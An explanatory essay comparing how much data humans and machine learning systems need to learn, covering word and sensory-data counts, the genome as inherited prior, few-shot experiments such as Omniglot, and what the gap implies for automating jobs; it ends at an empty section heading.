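# The gap in sample efficiency between humans and machines, and what it means for automation

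## What is sample efficiency, and why would it affect jobs?

Sample efficiency, also called data efficiency, describes how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People appear to be much more sample-efficient than machines. A teenager learns to drive in a few tens of hours, while companies train self-driving cars on millions or billions of miles. In *Learning From Observation*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun estimated that a person needs 20 hours of practice, while programs that imitate drivers need hundreds of thousands of hours and programs that learn by trial and error need millions. He took this to mean that the field was missing something big.

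This difference matters for jobs because much of what employers pay for is the ability to learn. A new bookkeeper learns how a particular firm does things in a few weeks, from a few hundred documents and some corrections. If a machine needs a million documents to learn as much, and the firm has ten thousand, the bookkeeper's job looks safe. It looks much less safe if the million documents exist elsewhere, or if the machine has already learned most of bookkeeping. A ratio comparing human and machine sample efficiency is therefore of little use in judging whether a job is safe unless we know what the ratio counts.

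### A curve rather than a number

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) describes data efficiency using curves that plot performance against the amount of training data. A more efficient learner reaches the same performance with less data, so its curve is further to the left. Two learners' curves rarely have the same shape, so the ratio between the amounts of data they need usually depends on the level of performance.

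In a hypothetical case, a clerk and a computer program both learn to assign invoices to the right account, and someone counts how many example invoices each needs.

| Invoices assigned correctly | Clerk needs | Program needs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 200 | 10 |
| 90% | 50 | 2,500 | 50 |
| 99% | 400 | 200,000 | 500 |

The program is 10 times less efficient than the clerk, or 500 times, depending on how good the work has to be.

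The comparison depends on whether earlier experience counts. Before taking the job, the clerk had handled some 5,000 bills, letters and receipts. If those are included, the clerk needed about 5,050 documents to reach 90%, while the program, which began with nothing, needed 2,500, so the program was more sample-efficient. The result changes for a program that its developer has already trained on 10 million documents of all kinds, and which needs only 100 invoices to reach 90%. This program uses twice as many new examples as the clerk and nearly 2,000 times as many in total.

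Experiments show both effects. *HuMam* (2025) compared two ways of training a controller for a humanoid robot. To reach a score of 240, the new method needed 15.8 million samples and the older one 18.2 million, a saving of 13%. To reach 260, the new method needed 20.2 million and the older one 35.0 million, a saving of about 42%. The starting point mattered in an experiment by Dubey and colleagues, reported by MIT Technology Review (2018), which redrew a simple video game so that ladders, monsters and keys were no longer recognizable. People who had finished the original in about a minute now took more than 20. The changes usually didn't affect how fast a learning algorithm improved, because it had started with no knowledge of what ladders were. Much of the players' apparent speed came from their prior, which is what a learner knows or assumes before it meets the new data.

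The driving contrast has the same weakness. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay, objects that the teenager's thirty hours come on top of nearly two decades of seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes accepted the point in a reply, but argued that nobody can give a general learning algorithm 18 years of varied experience in virtual worlds, videos and books, add 30 hours at the wheel, and get a competent driver. Counting earlier experience on both sides therefore seems to shrink the gap without closing it. For employment, the most important comparison is the one an employer would make, between an educated adult and a machine that has already had its general training.

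The level of performance matters for jobs too, because many jobs require high accuracy. Tucker and colleagues calculate that a system that gets each task right with probability *p* completes *p*/(1 − *p*) tasks on average before its first error. At 99% that is 99 tasks, and at 99.9% it is 999. Less than one percentage point of accuracy separates a tool that someone must check constantly from one that can run for weeks, and examples are usually hardest to find for the last point.

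Why they are hard to come by has as much to do with the work as with the learner. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, models a learner that masters any situation the first time it meets it and never forgets. If situation *k* turns up with probability *p*ₖ, the chance that the learner already knows the next situation after *t* trials is

L(t) = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)ᵗ.

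Suppose a learner masters each situation after seeing it once, but learns nothing from it about other situations. If a job consists of 100 equally common situations, the learner will be ready for 99% of new cases after seeing 500. If ten common situations make up half the work and ten thousand rare ones make up the other half, the same learner will be ready for only 51% after 500 cases. Engineers call rare situations that together make up a lot of the work a long tail, and they slow down any learner that has to encounter each one separately. Novikov's model leaves out generalisation, the use of one situation to handle another, as Novikov acknowledges. This is a large omission here, because much of what people do well is handling cases they have never seen.

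### How developers make a language model, and how people use it

The present argument mostly concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes their development in stages, each of which uses data differently.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. Developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, split into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The model predicts the next token, and an algorithm then adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, to make its predictions a little better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but hasn't been trained for a particular job.

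Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of material chosen for a purpose, such as radiological images or a law firm's contracts, and changes its weights again. The number of examples needed varies widely. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, trained one mid-sized model on 30 specialised tasks with between 50 and 5,000 examples each. The model needed a few dozen examples to match human performance on some tasks and thousands on others, and its score before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of how many a task would need.

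In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, called rollouts, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task.

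After training, the model's weights usually stay fixed. The model can still learn through in-context learning, in which a user puts instructions, documents or a few worked examples in its input and the model follows the pattern. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* judges that models often do this about as efficiently as people, whether the pattern is a writing style, a notation or the conventions of a codebase. But because the weights do not change, the model loses what it learned when the conversation ends, unless someone supplies the material again. The essay compares this to amnesia. An employee who learned quickly but forgot everything overnight would be useful in some jobs and frustrating in others.

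### Total data, marginal data and imitation lag

Arguments about the gap often slide between three quantities that answer different economic questions.

Total data is everything a learner has been trained on since it began. Patel estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that this is about 200 million tokens of language for a person reaching adulthood and tens or hundreds of trillions for a leading model. Total data affects whether anyone can build a system and who can afford to. In some fields the necessary data do not exist; Tucker and colleagues give the example of ancient languages, from which only a limited number of fragments survive. For ordinary office work, however, developers have already paid most of this cost, so an employer deciding whether to automate a task next year has no reason to count it again.

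That employer should care about marginal data, the extra examples an already trained learner needs for one new skill, because it governs how far automation spreads from one task to the next. If each new task takes fifty examples, a small firm can automate its own unusual procedures, but if each takes fifty thousand, only tasks that many firms share are worth automating. Patel thinks machines are still at a disadvantage here, because a pretrained model needs something like a hundred professors' worth of expert material to learn another programming language, and an educated person does not. Je and Raffel's results suggest that the comparison depends heavily on the task, so no single figure can summarize it.

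The third quantity, imitation lag, is the time between people mastering a task and a machine doing it well enough for someone to use it. It determines how long workers can earn a living from knowing something new. The lag depends on marginal data and on how fast examples accumulate, which can vary enormously. AlphaZero, a program for board games, played some 40 million games against itself, a figure Byrnes cites as essential to understanding the program. No human champion has played a thousandth as many. Despite this poor sample efficiency, the lag was short. *Learning to Play* (2026) observes that AlphaZero learned much faster than human champions do, because a computer can play against itself around the clock.

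Most jobs offer no such supply of practice, but machines could learn from the pooled experience of many workers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) estimates that 1,000 people in one occupation, recording their screens and wearing cameras, would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. The calculation works for occupations in which thousands of people do much the same thing, but not for a procedure that three people carry out in one laboratory. Forethought concedes that skills specific to a single role would take longer to learn, with the machine shadowing the person who has them.

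### Data, computing power and running cost

"Efficient" has at least three meanings in this debate, and a method can be better in one sense and worse in another. Sample efficiency refers to how much data is needed to learn something, compute efficiency to how many calculations training takes, and inference efficiency to how many calculations the finished model needs each time someone uses it.

As a rule of thumb, training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens of data takes roughly 6*ND* calculations, and producing each token afterwards takes roughly 2*N*. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer can get the same quality from a model half the size by training it on three times the data. Sample efficiency is then three times worse, and training takes 50% more computation. But each token the model produces takes half as much computation as before, and for a product with hundreds of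 millions of users, that saving easily outweighs the extra training.

Developers do use more training data to save on computing. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted formulas to more than 100 small models to find the best model to build when the budget must also cover many attempts at each question. The usual rule, which considers only training, is about 20 tokens per weight. Once they included the cost of use, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more data. Part of the gap between people and machines is therefore a business decision, because text has been cheap and computing expensive, and companies have had little reason to economize on text.

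Models can learn from less data if they use more computing power. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, about what Patel estimates a person takes in before adulthood. They went over the same text repeatedly, strongly limited how much the models could memorise, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well. That is the limit as computing power grows without bound, so nobody would get quite that saving in practice. Running eight models also takes eight times as much computing power as running one, but the team was able to train a single model to imitate the eight and keep 83% of the benefit from averaging. A fivefold saving is substantial for anyone short of data, but it is small compared with the gap between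 humans and machines, which Patel puts at close to a millionfold.

### Would slow learning protect anyone's job?

The argument that sample efficiency affects jobs depends on how much of a job is specific to its time and place. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point. A developer could train a classifier for the way this laboratory prepares its slides, but there would be another small task next week and a different one in the laboratory next door, and building a training process for each would cost more than it saved. People are worth employing because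 they don't need a custom training process for every task. On this view, slow machine learning protects work that is new, rare or constantly changing, including unusual tasks within jobs that look routine from outside.

The opposing argument is that a developer can train a machine once and then copy it, so even very inefficient training costs little per use. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* develops this argument in detail. Patel accepts much of it in the later essay, agreeing that companies can afford to train machines inefficiently on common tasks.

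Both sides agree that machines will take over tasks that many people perform in much the same way, and that it is hard to train machines for tasks nobody repeats. They disagree about how much paid work falls into each category and how long machines will have this weakness. AI developers disagree about the second point too. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, shares Patel's view that the inability to keep learning on the job is a major bottleneck, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said the problem may be easier than it seems. An Anthropic researcher predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In September 2026, Forethought still listed sample efficiency among the things AI does worse than people, though it expects AI systems that do AI research to find much better learning methods eventually.

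Suppose machines continue to need a hundred times as much data as people. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that people would then keep an economic niche only if two conditions both held. Automating the work, including data collection, training and running the model, would have to cost more than the wages it replaced. The work would also have to change faster than developers could retrain a model for it, and faster than the model could learn it from a few examples in context.

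## How much more data do machines see than people?

The largest figures for the gap come from counting words. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimated that people take in 200 million tokens by adulthood, assuming that they hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to 210 million words by the age of 18. A leading model's training set contains tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is between 50,000 and 1,000,000 times as many. Patel's "close to a million fold" is the top of that range. Patel also counts each word as one token, but correcting for that would change the ratio by perhaps a third, which is small compared with the existing 20-fold uncertainty.

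### Counting words

Research on child language gives similar numbers. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank extrapolated from samples of the speech around children and put the upper limit at about a million words a month. Patel's 2,000 words an hour comes to almost exactly that, so Patel's estimate for an average person is near the top of Frank's range. At that rate, a person would hear more than 200 million words by the age of 20, and reading two or three books a week since childhood would bring the total to about 400 million. Frank's lower limit, for children who hear little speech and don't add to it by reading, is about 100,000 words a month, or roughly 30 million by the age of 20.

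Warstadt and colleagues chose a figure between these limits when they launched the BabyLM Challenge in 2023, a competition to train language models on the amount of data available to a typical human learner (Wilcox et al., 2025). The larger of its two original datasets has 100 million words, about what the organisers think a 13-year-old has encountered. That may be too high. Samuel Knoche's *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* cites a study of children under four who heard a few million adult words a year, a rate that would give only tens of millions by the age of 12.

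The figures for models have changed much more. When Frank wrote, training sets ran from 500 billion tokens to a rumoured 3.6 trillion, and the gap was three to five orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Knoche lists newer open models trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. A model trained on 40 trillion has seen 100,000 times as many words as Frank's keen reader and over a million times as many as the 20-year-old from the quiet home. Knoche puts the gap for a 12-year-old at roughly four orders of magnitude, but it is more than five by the essay's own figures of 100 million words and tens of trillions of tokens. These word counts support Patel's range.

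It is much less clear that the ratio measures sample efficiency, because the two learners don't end up at the same level. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens has absorbed law, chemistry and dozens of languages, far more than a 12-year-old can talk about. Knoche notes that even the language models of 2022 were better than people at predicting the next word. Some of the extra text gives the model breadth that no person has, but dividing one total by the other counts all of it as inefficiency.

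Frank also worries that some of the apparent difference may come from the tests, since researchers usually give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give models hard reasoning problems. But Frank expects a gap to remain under fairer conditions, because adults pass most of the tests used on language models after reading far less. In 2023, models trained on only as much language as a person encounters could produce little more than incoherent text. Later BabyLM entries did better, as described below, but the early failures are hard to attribute to unfair tests.

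### Counting the senses

Children also see, hear and touch the things that people talk about. Knoche gives the example of a child who hears "zebra" while someone points at a striped, horse-shaped animal. The child already divides the world into animals and objects, so they only need to attach the new word to something familiar. A model that learns from text alone has to work out what a zebra is from the words that appear around "zebra". If children learn much of their language through this kind of experience, a count that leaves it out overstates how much more data machines see than people.

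LeCun has tried to put a number on what the count leaves out. In slides from 2024, which Knoche reproduces, LeCun took two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, and the 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake:

2,000,000 × 10 bytes × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

A training set of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, takes up 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By this measure, the four-year-old has received 57 times as much data as the model. At the same rate, the child would have received about 170 times as much by age 12.

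*Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes a much lower estimate from LeCun, that the optic nerve carries about one megabyte a second, a twentieth of the rate in the slides. At that rate, a child sees about 10¹⁴ bytes in four years, the same as the text used to train a large model. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) reports LeCun's estimate that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes too, and that a person would need 400,000 years to read it. The lower optic nerve rate explains most of the fall in the child's lead, from 57 times the model's data to no lead at all.

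Knoche's own correction also starts with the nerve fibres. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second, an eighth of what LeCun's slides assumed. The two eyes see mostly the same scene, so Knoche counts the second eye as adding only 20%. That gives about 12 million bits a second, and over the 200 million seconds that a child spends awake before turning 12,

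1.2 × 10⁷ bits × 2 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or about 300 terabytes. Knoche compares this with a corpus of 40 trillion tokens. If each token takes 16 bits to store, the child has received about 4 times as much. But text is predictable, and a good compression program could store it in about 4 bits a token, which makes the child's share about 15 times as large. Knoche prefers the second figure, because the retinal measurements already estimate information and ought to be set against compressed text. Hearing, touch and balance might double it.

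The machine has had several hundred thousand times as much data as the child when measured in words, but the child has had up to 15 times as much as the machine when measured in bits. The comparison in bits is uncertain because it rests on an extrapolation from guinea pigs. A reader who replied to the essay instead used a published estimate of a billion bits a second for all the senses together, which gives an upper limit of 4 × 10¹⁷ bits, more than a hundred times Knoche's total.

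Patel gets the opposite result by counting sensory input in tokens. He estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, so a leading model has still seen far more. That is roughly 25 to a few hundred tokens per waking second, while Knoche estimates that the eyes send the brain some 12 million bits per second. Patel is in effect assuming that a learner loses nothing when nearly all of that visual data is discarded. Knoche thinks a child's tokens would match or exceed a model's training set, but calculates only in bits, and nobody in the exchange gives a convincing rate for converting bits into tokens.

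Byrnes pointed out in reply that leading models learn from images as well as text. Knoche's comparison leaves those images out, but a comparison that counts what the child sees should include them.

### What blind and deafblind people can learn

Blind and deafblind people are evidence against the idea that people need so few words because they take in so much sensory data. Byrnes thinks vision supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5%, but warns that the calculation is disputed. Byrnes also says that people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except at tasks that directly need the missing sense. Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, but doesn't give a figure.

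In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern makes a weaker but more careful claim than Byrnes. Deaf and blind people, Gwern writes, do much worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. That is enough for the argument, which is about this ability. Frank's lower limit also supports the argument, since children who hear a tenth as much speech as others can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

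How much blindness reduces the total depends on whose estimate we use. If sight is 99% of the data, a blind child receives about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits by the age of 12, and the 40-trillion-token corpus is again larger, by a factor of about 7. If the other senses carry as much data as sight, as Knoche's allowance for them implies, the blind child still receives 15 times as much data as the corpus contains. Byrnes and Knoche differ by a factor of about 100 on how much data the other senses carry, and neither has measured it.

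The usual answer is that sensory data are highly redundant. A child looking at a kitchen for an hour receives billions of bits, but nearly all of them could be predicted from the previous second. The senses also overlap. Someone who can't see a cup can learn by touch that it is solid, hollow and likely to fall if pushed off a table. A blind child may therefore miss most of the bits that sighted children receive and still learn most of what they learn about objects and space.

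I find no way to use this answer that leaves Knoche's 15 intact.

If most of the bits carry nothing new, the blind child's success is easy to explain, but the sighted child's huge total is then a poor measure of how much there was to learn from. Experience of the world may well help children learn words, but the evidence from blindness suggests that it helps through its content and that the amount matters little.

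The content of the data could matter a good deal. Scientific American reported in 2024 on researchers at New York University who trained a model on footage from a camera worn by one child. Wai Keen Vong, the lead author, thought the right type of data could narrow the gap dramatically. Children also choose what to look at and can ask questions, and much of the speech they hear comes from adults who simplify it for them. Gwern accepts that choosing examples well could in theory account for the whole gap, but finds children's actual choices unimpressive. Knoche doubts that a carefully ordered upbringing explains much, because children pick up most of what they learn without a curriculum.

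### Did evolution do the pretraining?

Another objection to the word count is that people do not start from nothing. On this view, hundreds of millions of years of evolution correspond to a model's pretraining, and childhood is only the fine-tuning.

The size of the genome limits how far this can go. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the total is 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel says 3 gigabytes, which allows a whole byte for each pair.) The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. The brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, or connections between cells, so even if the entire genome described the brain, there would be one bit for every 25,000 synapses. Much of the genome serves other purposes. Only 1–2% of it codes for proteins, and people share many of their genes with yeast, which needs them just to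 run a cell.

A newborn therefore can't inherit anything like a set of trained weights. The genome does have room for the design of the learner: how cells connect, how connections change with experience, and what counts as a reward. Patel compares these to the settings that engineers choose before training. Those settings came from decades of experiments that nobody adds to a model's token count, so it seems fair to leave evolution out of the child's count too.

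But a small amount of inherited information can still save a learner a great deal of data. Frank mentions psychologists who think that infants are born with some knowledge of objects, agents and events, and others who think that the brain's structure merely leads children to acquire it quickly. Either the knowledge or the structure would fit in a few megabytes. The genome's size puts a rough limit on how much information people could inherit, but it is a poor guide to how many years of experience that information replaces.

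Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research and once worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, thinks rewards are the neglected part. He told Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), that machine learning tends to use mathematically simple goals, such as predicting the next token. The brain may have many goals for different regions, which switch on at different stages of development, forming a built-in curriculum.

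Marblestone borrows the mechanism from Byrnes. Older parts of the brain contain simple detectors, and one of them might trigger a flinch at anything small, dark and fast-moving. A separate region learns to predict the flinch from everything else the person has learned. Eventually the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to trigger it, although the genome contains nothing about words. The genome had to specify only the detector and the rule for attaching its crude signal to learned concepts. Patel remarked that a reward function takes about one line of code, so a thousand of them would need very little space.

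Some anatomical evidence supports this idea. Researchers cataloguing the cells of the mouse brain have found far more varied and specialised types in the older regions than in the cortex, where most learning seems to happen. We would expect this if the inherited detail were mostly in the reward system. The finding doesn't show that the detail makes learning faster, and biologists don't yet know how most of these cells connect or what they do. Marblestone calls the idea a personal hunch. Knoche agrees that inherited rewards play some part, and points to game-playing programs that explore much better when their designers reward them for finding something new. Copying the full set of human rewards would be harder, since it took evolution a vast number of lifetimes to produce.

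### What the gap leads people to expect

People who largely agree on the facts about human learning have drawn very different conclusions about machines. They disagree mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can learn and do the full range of things people can.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that there is a much better learning algorithm that nobody has found yet, and cites the human brain as proof. The brain's learning method has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and people with the same brain design that evolved on the savannah went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes expects that a machine using a comparable method could train from scratch on a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing that developers were using for language models in 2022. Byrnes guesses that this is "probably 5–25 years" away.

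Byrnes observes that people are eight billion copies of basically one brain design, and that someone who wants to take up industrial design can just learn it. If machines could do the same, nobody would need to develop a system for each occupation, and whatever protection machines' slow learning now gives unusual jobs would disappear from most of them at about the same time.

Byrnes's hardware estimate rests only partly on sample efficiency. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* derives it mainly from how much computing the brain seems to do and how much information it stores, which Byrnes puts at no more than about 100 billion bits, or 12 gigabytes. Most of that argument would therefore hold even if the data gap were shown to be smaller than it looks. Byrnes also complained that Knoche had wrongly credited him with an inference from the driving comparison, and Knoche conceded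 that the passage in his essay could give the wrong impression.

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, sees machines' slow learning as a sign that AGI is far off. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025) lists data efficiency among six problems that more computing will not solve, and calls AGI within five to ten years very unlikely. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), Bouchard calculates that people learn the strategy game StarCraft II more than 2,500 times as fast as DeepMind's program AlphaStar did. Bouchard argues that data on that scale will never exist for many jobs. Hardly anyone records psychotherapy sessions, important negotiations happen in private, and some factory tools appear in few videos or none. Nearly every occupation also keeps changing, so a slow learner would always be behind.

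The point about missing records is sound and applies to particular jobs whatever happens to AGI. Bouchard's wider claim, that language models can't go beyond their training data, has not held up. Bouchard's evidence in November 2025 was that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific field. During 2026, AI systems produced proofs that settled open problems in mathematics. These proofs show that systems can produce new knowledge even though they learn inefficiently.

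Knoche rejects the premise that Byrnes and Bouchard share, and attributes most of the gap to comparing experienced people with untrained networks, children who can see with models trained only on text, and large brains with small programs. Knoche thinks familiar methods could close most of the remaining gap, usually by using more computing. In the exchange with Byrnes, Knoche gave a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-learning program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The enlarged program would need over a thousand times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla. Byrnes doubts that size is the obstacle.

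The counts in this section can't settle the disagreement between Byrnes and Bouchard. Byrnes said that their positions sounded compatible, and an arrival date 15 years away would fit both. A large gap shows that better learning is possible, because people do it, but not how long it will take to discover. Knoche's argument is easier to test. The part about the volume of sensory data looks weak, given what blind people can do. The parts about earlier knowledge and brain size don't depend on that volume, and later sections cover the relevant experiments.

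The table compares each count with the same training set of 40 trillion tokens, so some ratios differ from the published ones. Every row uses total data, not marginal data.

| What is counted | Person's total | Who has had more | What the ratio can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, keen reader aged 20 (Frank) | 400 million | Model, 100,000 times | The gap in text at its smallest |
| Words, by age 18 (Patel) | 200 million | Model, 200,000 times | How much text current training uses, including text that pays for breadth |
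| Words, aged 20, little speech at home (Frank) | 30 million | Model, 1.3 million times | How little language a person can manage with |
| All senses, in tokens, by adulthood (Patel) | 10 billion to 1 trillion | Model, 40 to 4,000 times | The gap if a learner can discard most of what the eyes send |
| Sight to age 12, against stored text (Knoche) | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | Person, 4 times | That children are not short of raw data |
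| Sight to age 12, against compressed text (Knoche) | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | Person, 15 times | The same, in more comparable units, but with repetition in what the child sees still included |
| Senses other than sight, to age 12 | 2.4 × 10¹³ bits (Byrnes's share) to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ (Knoche's) | Anything from model, 7 times, to person, 15 times | Whether ordinary intelligence depends on a large volume of sensory data |

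## How quickly do people learn new skills?

People can learn a new word or rule from a handful of examples, but most need months or years to learn a job. Comparisons with machines usually test how people learn words and rules, although employers mostly pay for job skills. In both cases the learner starts with years of general experience, so the practice counts as marginal data, meaning data added to that experience.

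### Learning a word from one sentence

*Remembering New Words* (Wojcik, 2013) describes an experiment on three-year-olds by Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett. An adult casually asked each child to "bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." Seven to ten days later, 8 of the 19 children picked the chromium object out of a set of nine, when about two would have done so by guessing. After another ten weeks the children heard the word twice more, and about a week later 10 of the 19 understood it.

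Psychologists call this quick first guess at a meaning fast mapping. Children guess accurately, but *Prior Exposure and Toddlers’ Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words* points out that they do much worse when researchers test their memory later. Most experiments since Carey and Bartlett's have tested children straight away, so they don't measure how much children forget.

Young children can forget new words quickly. Wojcik reports a study by Horst and Samuelson in which two-year-olds worked out what a new word meant, but five minutes later couldn't pick out the right object from others that were equally unfamiliar. They did remember the word if an adult had named the object directly. Vlach and Sandhofer taught three-year-olds a word and found that about 70% understood it immediately afterwards, just over 30% after a week and just over 10% after a month. When the adult shook the object, repeated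 its name several times and had the child say it, more than 60% still understood the word after a month.

Some studies find smaller losses. *Neurophysiological evidence of single-shot semantic mapping in the developing brain* cites five in which young children remembered a word weeks or months after a single exposure, and three that found otherwise. But vocabulary usually grows slowly, which suggests that one exposure is rarely enough. *Prior Exposure* gives estimates that children hear 17,000 words a day and learn about 10 new ones every two weeks in their first two years. That is nearly 24,000 words heard for each word learned, although children also learn much else from what they hear.

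A language model that picks up a term from its input and loses it when the conversation ends is more like a child than it first appears, but for the child, repetition makes the word permanent. Gordon, Lowry and colleagues (2022), in *Word Learning by Preschool-Age Children*, taught nine words to 43 children aged four to six over consecutive days. The children differed in how many words they learned in the first session, but in later sessions they refined what they knew at a similar rate.

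### Recognizing a character after seeing it once

In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum released Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. In its best-known test, a person sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and must find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) puts the human error rate at 4.5%, and treats this as an upper limit because the participants answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy.

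Developers may train their programs on other alphabets before the test. The standard version allows 30 alphabets. A harder version allows five, which Lake and colleagues think is closer to most people's experience of reading and writing. Some developers also enlarge the training set by rotating each character and treating the result as a new one. The table gives error rates from Lake and colleagues and from Polis and Ilin's *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021).

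| Program | 30 alphabets | 30, with rotated copies | 5 alphabets | 5, with rotated copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Program Learning (2015) | 3.3% | – | 4.2% | – |
| Simple neural network (2015) | 13.5% | – | 23.2% | – |
| Prototypical network (2017) | 13.7% | 6.0% | 30.1% | – |
| AttentiveMatcher (2021) | 2.5% | 1.75% | 21% | 4.9% |

Bayesian Program Learning, which Lake's team built, matched people from the start. It represents each character as a short program for drawing it, made of pen strokes it can reuse in other characters. Its designers built in the knowledge that people draw characters with a pen, and it also learned from recordings of people drawing. The neural networks worked only from finished images, and with five alphabets they made several times as many mistakes.

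AttentiveMatcher, Polis and Ilin's network, compares two images part by part. Trained on 30 alphabets, it beat the human score, and it made no errors when it could match the 20 test characters by elimination, since all of them were different. When trained on only five, it got about a fifth of its answers wrong, but adding rotated copies of the training images brought it close to human accuracy. Lake and colleagues object to rotated copies because nobody grows up with so many alphabets. The objection is fair if the aim is to explain human learning, but a firm that is short of data can rotate its images for free.

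Recognition is one of five Omniglot tasks. People can also work out how someone drew a character, draw new versions of it, invent characters that would fit the same alphabet, and invent characters from scratch. When Bayesian Program Learning drew new versions, judges identified the machine's drawings 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By 2019 no newer program had attempted all five tasks. *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (2020) aimed to handle several with one model that combined neural networks with explicit pen strokes. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) gave people and image generators a similar drawing task with everyday sketches. The newest type of generator came closer to people than older types did, but its drawings were still less original and less recognizable than people's.

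General-purpose models also have trouble with these characters. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, showed models pairs of Omniglot images and asked whether one was a rotated copy of the other. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 75.6% of the time and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.9%; guessing would give 50%. With photographs of familiar things such as dogs and guitars, GPT-5.2 scored 99.5%. Both companies have since released stronger models, and people were tested on a different task. Still, the difference between photographs and characters suggests that these models relied heavily on having seen similar things before.

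### Following instructions in an invented language

People can also learn rules from a few examples and combine them. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, taught 25 adults a tiny language whose sentences stand for rows of coloured circles. "Dax" might mean red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. Other words modify the words around them. "Dax fep" means red three times, "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green, and "kiki" swaps the phrases on either side of it. Participants studied 14 examples and then had to interpret ten new instructions, such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug", which means blue, green, red, green.

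Participants got 80.7% of the answers exactly right, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any they had studied. The whole session took 23 minutes on average. The study's design favoured high scores, because the examples stayed on the screen and the researchers excluded five people who failed attention checks, along with answers from stages where a participant hadn't mastered the examples.

Lake and Baroni also trained a small neural network to do the task. They used 100,000 training episodes, each with a different set of randomly generated rules, up to 14 examples to study and 10 questions to answer. They then fixed the network's weights and gave it the 14 examples that people had seen. The best network was right 82.4% of the time when they sampled from its possible answers, and 100% of the time when they took its most likely answer. It needed no more new examples than people did, but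 in training it had gone through about 2.4 million examples of this one type of puzzle 50 times.

The training also didn't generalize very far. Networks trained by a similar method got every answer wrong on standard tests that required new sentence structures or longer outputs than those in training. The human participants had never practised this type of puzzle, and relied on what they knew from ordinary language and schooling.

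In *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, Irie and Lake (2024) conclude from experiments like this that ordinary training doesn't reward networks for learning as much as possible from a few examples, so they don't become good at it. They do when developers train them on thousands of small learning problems. Irie and Lake think language models get some of this practice by accident, because they have to predict such varied text. If so, fast learning is partly a skill that machines, and perhaps children, acquire from earlier learning.

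### What happens when experience stops helping

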